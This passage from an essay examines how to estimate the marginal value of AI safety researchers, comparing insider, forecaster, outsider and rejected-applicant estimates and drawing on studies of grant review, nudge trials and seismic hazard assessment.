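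This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, since their advantage over specialists on other subjects didn't appear here. But it doesn't show that the specialists' 3 percent is right, because someone can correctly predict that AI will become good at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. Neither group's record includes any question about what safety research achieves.

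Superforecasters don't always expect slower progress than specialists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037.

Safety researchers can reply that selection also affects the superforecasters. A forecaster who became convinced that AI was an emergency might have left forecasting to work on safety, which would move one high estimate from the superforecasters to the insiders. Some may well have done this, but a great many would have had to leave to explain the gap. If superforecasters had started with a median of 3 percent and a spread of one power of ten, losing the most worried tenth would have lowered their median only to 2.2 percent. Almost two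 thirds would have had to leave to lower it to 0.38 percent.

The filter could also have worked in the other direction, because people who agree to spend months on a tournament about human extinction are probably more interested in the subject than other superforecasters. The organizers could check both possibilities by asking a few short questions of everyone on an earlier list of superforecasters, including those who have changed careers.

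Forecasters are easier to recruit for long tasks than machine-learning researchers, because many are used to being paid for this kind of work. But there are far fewer forecasters, and they would need time to learn what safety researchers do. If safety researchers taught them, they would learn the safety researchers' own account of that work.

### Estimates of what safeguards would do

Outside experts have at least estimated how much particular measures would reduce specific risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if people carry on as usual.

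The experts also estimated the risks if people took cost-effective precautions. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, their estimates fell for every risk. Only five stayed above 10 percent, but all 24 stayed above 5 percent. These experts evidently believed that precautions help but leave a lot of danger.

Their answers still differ greatly from estimates of marginal risk reduction. A loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so most of the outcomes they had in mind would not threaten humanity's survival. One of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent was environmental harm, and another was inequality and unemployment, which few technical safety researchers work on. The precautions would also include laws and company practices that may need no new research.

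In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters a narrower question: what is the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people? The median specialist estimated 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. The estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if those models had safeguards and screening of synthetic gene orders was compulsory.

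On these numbers, the measures would remove almost three quarters of the risk. Some of the specialists work in biosecurity and may have wanted to believe that its methods succeed. The specialists also estimated the effect of having all the measures in force, whereas a prospective safety researcher needs to know how much one person would add.

To convert it into microdooms per researcher, someone has to estimate how much sooner extra research would bring the measures into effect. If 100 additional researchers working for a year brought them in one year earlier, they would together reduce the risk by 1.1 percentage points, and each would reduce the chance of such an epidemic by 110 in a million. If one such epidemic in a thousand led to an existential catastrophe, that would be 0.11 microdooms per researcher. The 100 researchers and the one-in-a-thousand figure are invented, but forecasters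 could estimate when a safeguard will take effect and later check whether they were right, which they can't do with tractability as a whole.

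## Specialists in other fields, outside evaluators and people who left

Few machine-learning researchers or forecasters have had to judge whether a whole research field deserves its funding. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued in "Criteria for Scientific Choice" (1963) that people in neighboring fields should help make that judgment.

Weinberg worried about the panels of specialists that advised the US government on research spending. He wrote that on these panels "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same." He argued that nothing seems quite as important to an expert in oceanography as oceanography, so a panel of such experts always asks for more money, people and training for it.

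Weinberg wanted specialists to help judge their own field, because only they can say whether it is ready for rapid progress and whether its researchers are any good. But the case for funding the field at all depends on what it does for technology, other sciences and human welfare, and he thought specialists were badly placed to assess that. He therefore wanted panels on high-energy physics to include low-energy physicists, and panels on nuclear energy to include people from conventional energy.

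Published criticism doesn't solve the problem, in his view, because authors and editors in a narrow field share the same unstated assumptions. Transformer describes a similar pattern in AI safety, where many researchers publish on the community's own forums. A common reason they give for avoiding academic conferences is that they already work with everyone they want to talk to. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability research keep rediscovering existing methods. If the complaint is fair, insiders are crediting their field with results that other fields already had, and only people in those fields would notice.

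### When the neighbors are rivals

Specialists in neighboring fields may be biased too, because their fields compete for the same money and people and gain when a rival is rated poorly. Weinberg's own ratings are an example. He gave high-energy physics poor marks, partly because it used up talented people who could have contributed more elsewhere. He gave nuclear energy, his own field, very high marks, while admitting that he was "not unbiased." He thought that with a tenth of the effort going into crewed spaceflight, engineers could develop reactors within 10 or 15 years that would give humanity energy for millions of years. More than 60 years later, breeder reactors of this kind supply almost none of the world's electricity, although cheap uranium is part of the reason.

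In *Two Open Letters* (1964), Victor Weisskopf and Weinberg argued about the poor marks Weinberg had given high-energy physics. Weisskopf, who ran CERN, the European laboratory for the field, accepted all of Weinberg's criteria but still concluded that high-energy physics was central to science because it studies the particles that make up all matter. Weinberg replied that few scientists in other fields were waiting for its results, and that the real issue was how fast to push it "relative to competing branches of science." Although they agreed on the criteria, each man reached a verdict that favored his own field.

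Adding rivals to a panel helps only to the extent that their bias offsets the insiders' bias. If five insiders overestimate a researcher's value 33-fold, as entrants do in the model of honest people, and five rivals underestimate it threefold, the geometric mean of all ten estimates is still 3.3 times too high.

It would be better to ask people who use a field's results. Weinberg pointed out that a project director who has to finish a reactor on time routinely judges which research is helping, and is usually worth listening to. In AI safety, this might be an engineer who has to keep a deployed system from misbehaving, or an insurer who has to pay if it does. They lose out if they rely on useless research, and they don't compete for the field's grants. But their experience is with everyday failures, so they could better judge whether safety methods work now than whether they would prevent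 a catastrophe.

Weinberg thought this kind of outside judgment was necessary only for science that makes serious demands on society's resources. He was happy for society to rely on specialists' own judgment when supporting small fields. AI safety was a small field in 2009, but it is harder to call it one now that its donors expect to give about $1.85 billion in a year.

### Specialists in other risks

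People who study nuclear war, pandemics or volcanic eruptions also have to estimate how much preparation lowers the chance of something that has never happened. They could be useful judges of AI safety research, and some have compared it with their own work.

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared AI safety with research on resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. Examples are mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. All four authors are associated with research on these foods, and two have also published on AI safety.

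The comparison used two sets of inputs. David Denkenberger supplied one, using a survey for the most speculative numbers. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that works on resilient foods, had sent the survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight answered, including two of the paper's authors, and four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED. Anders Sandberg supplied the other set himself. The table shows the average inputs and the results.

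| | Denkenberger and survey | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential from a full-scale nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Loss from a sudden 10% fall in food production | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the nuclear-war loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years that preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Value of the next dollar, relative to AI safety | 400 times | 100 times |
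| Value of the 100 millionth dollar, relative to AI safety | 6 times | 4 times |

The results are much closer than the inputs. Sandberg expected a nuclear war to do a sixth of the long-term damage that the survey respondents expected, but he also expected preparation to cost half as much and last almost four times as long, which nearly cancels the difference. He and the respondents disagree by a factor of more than 400 about the damage from a smaller food shock. Someone who saw only the results might think they independently confirmed each other.

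Both versions use the same inputs for AI safety, which came from people close to that field. Denkenberger and colleagues adapted them from a student project at Oxford, Daniel Dewey, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped make the interactive tool described earlier. They considered this model the only credible public one. It assumes that the field has about 500 people, that doubling the work would avert an extra 3 percent of bad outcomes, and that each researcher who joins now leads to 2.3 researchers in the end, counting the first. With the model's average AI risk of about 5 percent, multiplying these averages gives roughly 10 microdooms for a career. Without the extra recruits, it would be under 5.

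The comparison between resilient foods and AI safety doesn't provide an outside estimate of what AI safety research achieves. The survey didn't ask about that, although one more question would have produced eight estimates of tractability. If the AI safety inputs are too high, resilient foods compare even better than the paper claims. But the authors and half of the survey's respondents also had reasons to overrate resilient foods. If both estimates are too high by the same factor, the ratio is still right. Denkenberger and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the two halves of their model have different structures and the biases may not cancel.

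The ratio also depends heavily on how much each field has already spent. People had put less than $1 million directly into resilient foods, whereas the paper assumes AI safety will get $3 billion anyway. It also assumes returns diminish logarithmically, so the advantage falls from 400 times to 6 times after $100 million of spending. Nobody has measured how fast returns diminish in either field.

These specialists compete with AI safety for money, but they show no sign of having lowered their estimates of its value. They raised several of the original model's AI inputs, such as the size of the risk. A rival can also gain from a high estimate of AI safety, because beating a cause that donors already admire is a good way to attract them. In the companion paper *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues gave 50 to 88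 percent odds that spending about $40 million to prepare for a collapse of industry would do more good per dollar than AI safety. They still thought AI safety was more important overall and should get more money in total.

Such generosity may mean that they aren't very far outside the field. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the summit for leaders in existential risk, helped fund the resilient-foods paper. An engineer who assesses accidents at nuclear plants or a virologist with no link to the movement would be more independent but need time to learn what safety researchers do.

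Specialists in research policy could help with a different part of the estimate. They study how often research programs deliver what their advocates promise, and how much faster results come when budgets grow. Weinberg notes that in 1952 the United States began a fairly large effort to control nuclear fusion because people thought success was much closer than it turned out to be. A hundred such cases could show how far specialists typically overestimate progress in their own fields, but not whether a technical success in AI safety would prevent a catastrophe.

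### Paying someone else to check

Donors can hire someone to evaluate an organization without waiting for neighboring fields to take an interest. The 2021 critique of effective altruism proposed that the movement pay relatively independent people to critically assess its main organizations, since most organizations assessed themselves. The list included 80,000 Hours and two research centers that worked on AI safety, but not Open Philanthropy. The author didn't think an unbiased evaluation of Open Philanthropy was realistic, because nearly everyone who might do one depended on its money.

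The critique praised ALLFED for publishing a cost-effectiveness analysis, which few organizations concerned with the long-term future had done. A moderately rigorous independent review of the numbers produced a noticeably lower estimate.

Such a gap can be large. A researcher at Rethink Priorities later spent about 10 hours analyzing a pilot project to show that people could scale up food production quickly in a nuclear winter, and another 5 to 10 hours revising the analysis after feedback from ALLFED. The researcher's extremely rough estimate, as they described it, was a cost of $260 million for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed, or $2.6 million per microdoom. The ranges that Denkenberger and colleagues published for resilient foods equal $500 to $500,000 per microdoom with the survey inputs and about $1,250 to $33,000 with Sandberg's inputs.

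The outside figure is therefore worse than the pessimistic end of both ranges. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between a single pilot project and a whole research program. The evaluator, Rethink Priorities, also wasn't completely independent, since it belongs to the same movement. Outside evaluators sometimes reach favorable conclusions too. Another research group estimated that campaigning for governments to prepare for nuclear and volcanic winters would be about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell-recommended charity.

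Someone later used the Rethink Priorities figure to assess donations to resilient-food work, assuming the donations would achieve about a third as much per dollar as the pilot project. A person at ALLFED objected that the figure should be raised instead, because ALLFED had received so little money that its best opportunities were still available. An evaluator who doesn't know the field can't easily tell whether such an objection is special pleading or useful information.

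If 15 to 20 hours is enough for a rough estimate, evaluating AI safety projects would be cheap. A donor could pay two teams, one from inside the movement and one with no ties to it, to assess the same project without seeing each other's work. The difference between their estimates of tractability would show how much the choice of evaluator matters, but not which team was right.

A team with no ties to the field may be hard to find. Transformer reports that almost any AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners elsewhere in the field or at an AI company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of another organization, whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties needn't affect METR's results, because it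 evaluates models, not grants. But someone with similar ties who evaluated whether safety grants achieve anything would be judging friends' work while being paid by the people who had approved the grants.

### GiveWell looks at the Singularity Institute

The charity evaluator GiveWell looked at the field when it was tiny, before GiveWell had any stake in it. In June 2010, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote about the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He believed AI carried enormous risks and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject, but he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

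In the comments he said that none of the proposals he had heard for directly reducing existential risk seemed likely to do more for human survival than ordinary good works, which leave the world with more resources and skills. He was also bothered that the arguments for these charities would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff. One reader replied that a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly lower the risk by one in a billion, or 0.001 microdooms. The reader thought this was too large a reduction to dismiss out of hand, but accepted that other uses of the money might do more good.

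In early 2011 Karnofsky interviewed members of the institute. He again accepted that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but his intuition was that the institute's work wouldn't help. In the per-doubling formula, this means he granted a substantial baseline risk but put the tractability of the institute's work close to zero.

Karnofsky admitted that he knew little about AI research, so he looked for indirect evidence. The people who seemed best qualified to judge mostly ignored the institute's arguments or disagreed with them. He also wanted to see achievements that others had tried and failed to reach, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The institute answered that publishing insights into advanced AI could be dangerous. It also named two impressive supporters, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days asking around for a good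 rebuttal and hadn't found one. Karnofsky said that a talk with Tallinn might change his mind, but in January 2012 he still stood by his original post.

His doubts about the institute's approach look reasonable in hindsight, since one of its leaders later wrote that its main research push had largely failed. But his test would also have rejected a group that was right and had nothing to sell. GiveWell had its own leanings too, because it was looking for charities with strong evidence behind them and had been recommending charities that competed with the institute for donations.

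Karnofsky later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of AI safety. An outside evaluator who is persuaded that a field matters may well join or fund it, and so become an insider. The evaluators who remain outside are increasingly those who weren't persuaded, so their low estimates are partly the result of selection, just as insiders' high estimates are. A comparison group of evaluators should therefore include everyone who began an assessment, including those who later became insiders.

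### People who considered the field and said no

A survey of insiders misses people who seriously considered a career in AI safety and chose another one. In the model of honest people, the geometric mean estimate is 33 microdooms among the 16 percent who join and about 0.5 among the 84 percent who decline. The geometric mean of both groups, weighted by their shares, is 1 microdoom, the true value. Most forecasters and machine-learning researchers never considered the career, so adding their answers wouldn't correct the selection bias in this way.

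The survey's result would depend on how it weighted people who joined against people who declined. With 100 of each, counted equally, the geometric mean would be about 4 microdooms. To weight the two groups by their actual sizes, the organizers would need to know roughly how many people decline for each one who joins.

Some bias in who replies would distort the result less. Suppose decliners who estimated more than 1 microdoom were twice as likely to answer as those who estimated less. The geometric mean of their answers would rise from 0.5 to about 0.85, and the properly weighted result would be 1.5 microdooms instead of 1, a much smaller error than getting 33.

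A shift in what decliners believe would be more serious. Someone who has turned down a career that might have saved the world has a motive to decide that it wouldn't have. If this cut every decliner's estimate to a third, the weighted result would fall from 1 to 0.4 microdooms. Tripling the estimates of those who joined would raise it only to 1.2, because far fewer people joined. It is therefore best to ask people for their estimates before they decide whether to join.

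Organizations that give career advice are probably the easiest way to find people who considered AI safety and then did something else. 80,000 Hours, for example, presumably advises many of them. It could ask everyone who first contacts it for advice how much risk they think one more researcher averts, then pass the answers to an outside team, which would follow up later.

### Rejected applicants

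Training programs have long lists of applicants they rejected. According to Transformer, applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, and the program is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

Rejected applicants wanted to join, so in the model their estimates passed the same threshold as those of the people who got in. This means they can't stand in for people who declined to join. If the program chose on ability alone, a survey of rejected applicants would still give about 33 microdooms. But they can help show what happens to beliefs after people join. A program that doesn't want to use the lottery suggested earlier could compare the later estimates of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of applicants who narrowly got one. With 50 people in each group and the same spread of estimates as among entrants in the model, a gap of less than about 1.5-fold could easily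 be due to chance.

Resentment could make that gap too large. A rejected applicant may take comfort in believing that the field achieves little. Someone who plans to apply again has the opposite motive, and might also give a flattering answer in case the program sees it. An outside team should therefore run the survey and promise not to show individual answers to the program. Resentment may be weaker when nearly everyone gets rejected, since few applicants will take it personally.

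### People who left

Former safety researchers know about failed projects and internal doubts that outsiders don't see, and their salary no longer depends on the field. Some have publicly explained why they left, such as Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit because he thought current methods would be enough. But people who publish such accounts are probably unusual, since someone who drifted into another job after two mildly disappointing years has little reason to write about it.

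People who left the field have their own biases, some against it and some in its favor. A person who fell out with a manager may dismiss the whole organization's work, and a person who was exhausted may be relieved to conclude that the work was hopeless. But many people who left presumably still have friends in the field, and some still live with them. They may also want to return or need a reference. These are all reasons to describe their old work kindly, even to themselves.

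Among people who left the field, the least biased are probably those who left for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it, such as a partner's job abroad or a funder running out of money. They have an insider's knowledge and weren't selected for pessimism. If their employers had recorded their estimates of the field's value before they left, someone could ask them again two years later. A fall would suggest that working in the field had kept their estimates high, unless they had since learned something discouraging.

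## How an insider estimate can be corrected

Leaving AI safety researchers out of a survey of the field's value removes their bias but also their knowledge. Whether this makes the estimate more accurate depends on how large each is. An economist has measured both in medical research.

### Grant reviewers at the NIH

At the US National Institutes of Health, committees of working scientists score grant applications. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied 93,558 applications, of which the agency funded 24,404. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

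Good scientists have more citations, so Li couldn't compare applicants who had close reviewers with those who had none. Each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. She measured quality by counting citations to papers that each applicant published on the proposed topic within a year of the review. This worked for rejected applications too, because scientists have often nearly finished the research before they apply for these grants.

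Each additional permanent committee member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, from an average of about 21 percent. Roughly three quarters of that increase was favoritism unrelated to quality. But committees were also over 50 percent more responsive to an application's quality when a permanent member was close to the applicant. Li estimated that if committees had ignored these ties, the research they funded would have earned two to three percent fewer citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

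The reviewers in Li's study chose among biomedical projects and didn't have to judge whether biomedical research deserved its budget. Her method also can't detect a bias shared by the whole profession, because the citations come from that same profession. Her results are therefore a better reason to let safety researchers rank projects in their field than to trust their estimates of what the field achieves.

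Researchers don't always favor work close to their own expertise. In an experiment at a US medical school, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 proposals from a pool of 150, without revealing who had written them. The researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a 10-point scale.

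Boudreau and colleagues think experts noticed more of the flaws, and found the pattern inconsistent with self-interest. Li may have found the opposite because NIH reviewers, unlike those in Boudreau's study, know whose work they are judging. Unless we know which effect is stronger in AI safety, we can't tell from a researcher's closeness to the work whether to adjust their estimate up or down.

### Forecasts by people who run the trials

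A nudge is a small change, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that steers people's behavior without forbidding anything or paying them. In *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos collected 126 randomized trials from two US "nudge units," teams that test such changes for government agencies. The trials covered more than 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

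DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people to forecast both averages. The table shows median forecasts for the nudge-unit trials.

| Forecasters | Number | Median forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had run no field experiments | 86 | 5.0 |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 42 | 3.5 |
| Nudge-unit staff | 28 | 1.95 |
| Actual result | | 1.4 |

The staff had the most to gain from believing that nudges work well, yet they gave the lowest and most accurate forecast. As far as DellaVigna and Linos knew, the staff had no systematic estimate to look up, but they had watched their own trials succeed and fail. Their median forecast for the journal trials, which they knew less well, was 3.3 points, far below the actual 8.7. Each group seems to have extrapolated from the results it saw most often.

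The samples were small, and DellaVigna and Linos recruited people through email lists and Twitter. Still, the pattern suggests that insiders can judge their work well if they regularly see how it turns out. AI safety researchers see how their experiments turn out, but not how much those experiments lower the chance of a catastrophe.

### When many outsiders beat many insiders

Statisticians often score estimates by their mean squared error, the average of the squared distance from the truth:

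mean squared error = bias² + variance

The expected squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance. Bias is the average error, and variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers scatter. Suppose insiders overestimate a researcher's value tenfold on average, which is a bias of 1 in powers of ten, and their answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that outsiders have no bias but know so little that their standard deviation is 1.5. The expected squared error is then 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 for one insider and 1.5² = 2.25 for one outsider, so a donor who can ask only one person should ask the insider.

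A donor who can ask many people should ask outsiders, because averaging reduces the scatter in outsiders' estimates but not the bias that insiders share. Two independent outsiders together score 1.13, which is better than one insider, and three score 0.75, which is better than any number of insiders. The table adds cases in which the outsiders aren't independent or are biased themselves. All the inputs are invented.

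| Who answers | One person | Average of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders who overestimate tenfold | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Unbiased, independent outsiders | 2.25 | 0.02 |
| Unbiased outsiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.47 |
| Outsiders who all underestimate tenfold on average | 3.25 | 1.02 |
| Insiders, after a correction that is off by a factor of two | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Outsiders may make correlated errors because they have read the same few articles about AI. If the correlation is r and each answer has a variance of s², the average of n answers has a variance of s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n). With a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 outsiders' answers is only about as precise as the average of five independent answers.

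If outsiders all underestimate the field's value tenfold, asking 100 of them is no better than asking 100 insiders who all overestimate it tenfold. Machine-learning researchers, for example, might underestimate it because they compete with safety researchers for students. Averaging the two groups' estimates would cancel these errors because they are equal and opposite, but in practice no one knows whether the real errors are.

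Insiders' estimates become much more accurate if someone can measure their bias and subtract it. Even a correction that is wrong by a factor of two lowers the score of 100 insiders from 1.00 to 0.09 (lower is better), which beats the score of outsiders whose errors are correlated.

### Asking better questions

If a survey collects each factor separately, its organizers can replace the inputs for which better evidence exists. Suppose an insider gives a baseline risk of 40 percent, tractability of 10 percent per doubling and replaceability of 10 percent. In a field of 1,100 people, the resulting estimate is 47 microdooms per added researcher. Replacing the baseline risk with the machine-learning researchers' median of 10 percent lowers the estimate to 12. If a study of runners-up for safety jobs then put replaceability at 50 percent, the estimate would fall to 6.6, and only the tractability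 figure would still come from the insider.

O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists about importance and tractability separately, and found eight research areas that they rated as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. These areas involved either security engineering or understanding the internal workings of AI models. This distinction would be useful to someone deciding where to add one researcher.

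Organizers should multiply each person's risk and tractability answers together before combining results across respondents. Of the two respondents described earlier, one gave a risk of 80 percent and tractability of 0.1 percent, and the other gave 5 percent and 10 percent. Their average risk is 42.5 percent and their average tractability is about 5 percent. Multiplying these averages would give an estimate that doubling the field removes 2.1 percentage points of risk, although neither respondent thinks it would remove more than 0.5.

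Mixing answers from different groups causes a similar problem. An insider may give a low tractability estimate because they think the risk is 90 percent and the problem is nearly hopeless. Combining that estimate with an outsider's risk of 10 percent gives a result neither of them believes. To avoid this, the questionnaire could include the question "If the risk were 10 percent, what share of it would doubling the field remove?" and repeat it for 50 percent.

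Organizers can also have researchers rank areas other than their own, so that nobody can promote their own work or put every area first. But Li's results suggest that people judge less accurately outside their specialty. A ranking of areas within AI safety also can't show whether researchers overrate the whole field, so the list should include some outside work, such as pandemic preparedness and malaria prevention.

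Survey organizers can easily ask respondents who funds them and when they entered the field, but the answers are useful only in a large survey. Suppose grant-funded researchers give estimates twice as high as other researchers do. If estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 0.45 powers of ten, as among entrants in the model of honest people, a survey needs about 35 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the standard deviation is one power of ten, it needs more than 170 per group. Organizers should record these details in broad categories, because an exact entry date and employer could identify someone in such a small field.

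Entry dates are hard to interpret, because higher estimates among long-serving researchers could come from learning, motivated reasoning or the departure of doubters. Surveys before and after an introductory course would help to separate these explanations. Suppose the people starting a course have a geometric mean estimate of 2 microdooms, and those who later join the field had a mean of 10 at the start and 15 at the end. Selection would then account for a factor of five and changes of mind for a factor of 1.5. The organizers would also have to survey people who dropped out.

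The factor of 1.5 would still reflect persuasion as well as knowledge, since people from the field usually teach such courses. Organizers could have well-informed critics teach a randomly chosen half of the groups. If the two halves finished with very different estimates, the students would have learned their teachers' opinions as well as facts.

### Shrinking the estimate

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued that donors shouldn't take a charity's estimated value literally even if the estimate is unbiased. They should combine it with what they would have expected before seeing it, called a prior, and give the estimate less weight the less reliable it is. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves in powers of ten, the calculation is:

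corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = v ÷ (v + e)

v is the variance of the true values of comparable projects, and e is the variance of the estimate's errors. The table shows the correction for an insider's estimate of 33 microdooms, assuming the true values have a standard deviation of one power of ten.

| Standard deviation of the estimate's errors (powers of ten) | Result with a prior of 0.1 microdooms | Result with a prior of 1 microdoom |
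|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The nudge forecasts support some shrinkage. The median of all 237 forecasts was 4 percentage points, so a forecast of zero would have been closer to the actual 1.4. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares experts' forecasts for these trials, and for experiments on exercise and vaccination, with simple rules such as assuming that a treatment has no effect. According to its title, the simple rules did at least as well as the experts.

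Choosing the prior for AI safety is difficult. A donor who assumes that safety research is typically about as cost-effective as the best global health charities would set the prior at around 0.0125 microdooms per researcher-year. A donor who compares it with the early years of a successful engineering field would choose a much higher prior. Someone who thinks advanced AI has no useful precedent would reject both comparisons.

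Shrinkage can also fail when donors apply it to a survey average. In the first model, the average of 100 entrants has a standard error of only 0.045 powers of ten. A donor who puts that figure into the formula gives the average a weight of 0.998, so the estimate stays at 33 microdooms. The error variance has to include any bias the respondents share, but donors can't tell how large that bias is from a survey of insiders.

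Li could use shrinkage more safely on the NIH committees, because she had measured how their applications turned out and observed the same committees at several meetings. After she corrected for luck, between a quarter and a third of committees were still more likely to fund lower-quality applications. She suggests that some of these committees may have deliberately favored other things, such as new investigators.

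### Modeling the filter

A statistical selection model estimates the full set of answers from those that passed a filter. DellaVigna and Linos used one to correct the results of nudge trials published in journals. Trials whose strongest result fell just above the usual threshold for statistical significance were over four times as common as those whose strongest result fell just below it, which suggests that researchers or journals had held back the weaker results. They estimated that trials without a significant result had a 10 percent chance of being published. Correcting for this lowered the average effect from 8.7 to 3.2 percentage points.

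The correction moved the estimate toward the nudge units' 1.4 points, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.9, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 7. The result also depended on the assumed shape of the distribution. DellaVigna and Linos found the usual bell curve too restrictive, so they used a mixture of bell curves. In the 2022 version of *RCTs to scale*, they attribute about 70 percent of the gap between the two sets of trials to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

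A similar correction for AI safety careers would depend even more on assumptions. Suppose a survey of insiders gives a geometric mean of 33 microdooms, and the organizers somehow know that people join only if their estimate is above 10. They still have to assume how widely estimates varied among everyone who considered the career.

| Assumed standard deviation before the filter (powers of ten) | Implied true value (microdooms) | Expected standard deviation among entrants | Implied share who join |
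|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 0.42 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 1.4% |

The same survey result is consistent with true values that differ almost 900-fold. The standard deviation of entrants' answers would be nearly the same in all three cases, and in a survey of 100 people, chance alone would typically change the measured figure by at least 0.03. The share of people who join differs much more between the cases, so a rough count of those who declined would improve the correction more than surveying hundreds of extra insiders would.

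Selection models are also more reliable when some factor affects whether people join the field but not what they believe. A change in visa rules, for example, might keep some applicants out regardless of their estimates. Comparing people who applied just before and just after the change would show how selection works without relying so heavily on an assumed bell curve. But such a change would rarely affect many safety researchers at once.

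### Separate roles for advocates and evaluators

A funder would like to tell its experts that "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest," as Li put it in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Separating the two is difficult, but engineers who assess earthquake risks at nuclear sites have a procedure that attempts it.

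Large earthquakes are rare, and specialists often interpret the limited record differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore publishes guidelines for expert assessments, based on the work of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) is the current version. "Proponent experts" argue for particular interpretations. According to the NRC's glossary, "evaluator experts" consider the data, listen to the proponents and each other, and challenge the technical basis of the proponents' conclusions. The evaluators then judge how credible the competing interpretations are.

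The procedure aims to represent the whole range of technically defensible interpretations as well as the most credible ones. According to the NRC, specialists have consistently used it for more than 15 years to model earthquake sources and ground motion at critical facilities.

In an AI safety version, safety researchers would argue that their work lowers the risk, and critics that it achieves little or does harm. The evaluators might be reliability engineers, statisticians and specialists in research policy who don't depend on safety funding. They would question both sides for several days and then give their own estimates of tractability. Insiders would contribute their knowledge, but their estimates wouldn't count toward the result.

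A National Academies panel that reviewed the original SSHAC report warned that its general applicability was "more apparent than real," because nuclear facilities had influenced it so strongly. AI safety differs greatly from seismology, because evaluators can test a seismologist's model against past earthquakes but have no such test for a claim about tractability. Evaluators might give the most weight to whoever argued best. If they spent months on the subject, they might also become insiders, as Karnofsky did.

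### The case against deferring to outsiders

Some people in the field think that AI safety discussions already rely too much on other people's opinions. Ten people may give the same answer because nine of them heard it from the tenth, and treating their answers as independent counts one opinion ten times. This is a real problem for surveys of outsiders, where even a modest correlation between errors matters. It is probably worse for insiders, who read the same forums and often know each other. A questionnaire can reduce the problem by asking where each number came from. If nine respondents name the same article, the organizers can count their answers as roughly one.

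Another objection is that outsiders can't see some of the best evidence. A researcher who realizes that a dangerous AI would be easy to build has good reason not to explain why in public. Such secrets would mostly raise estimates of baseline risk, though they could also affect tractability. Evaluators could hear them in confidence, but other people can't check a secret argument, so they can't tell whether a researcher has one or is merely worried.

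The strongest objection is that outsiders know too little, which is a good reason not to replace an insider's estimate with an average of uninformed guesses. Boudreau and colleagues found evidence that experts' rankings were more informative than averages from larger groups of less expert people, especially for the best proposals. The objection is weaker against methods that correct insiders' estimates or have insiders explain their evidence to someone else, because these methods use what insiders know.

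### A proposed survey

The design below is a proposal that combines the more practical remedies. Nobody appears to have run a survey like it.

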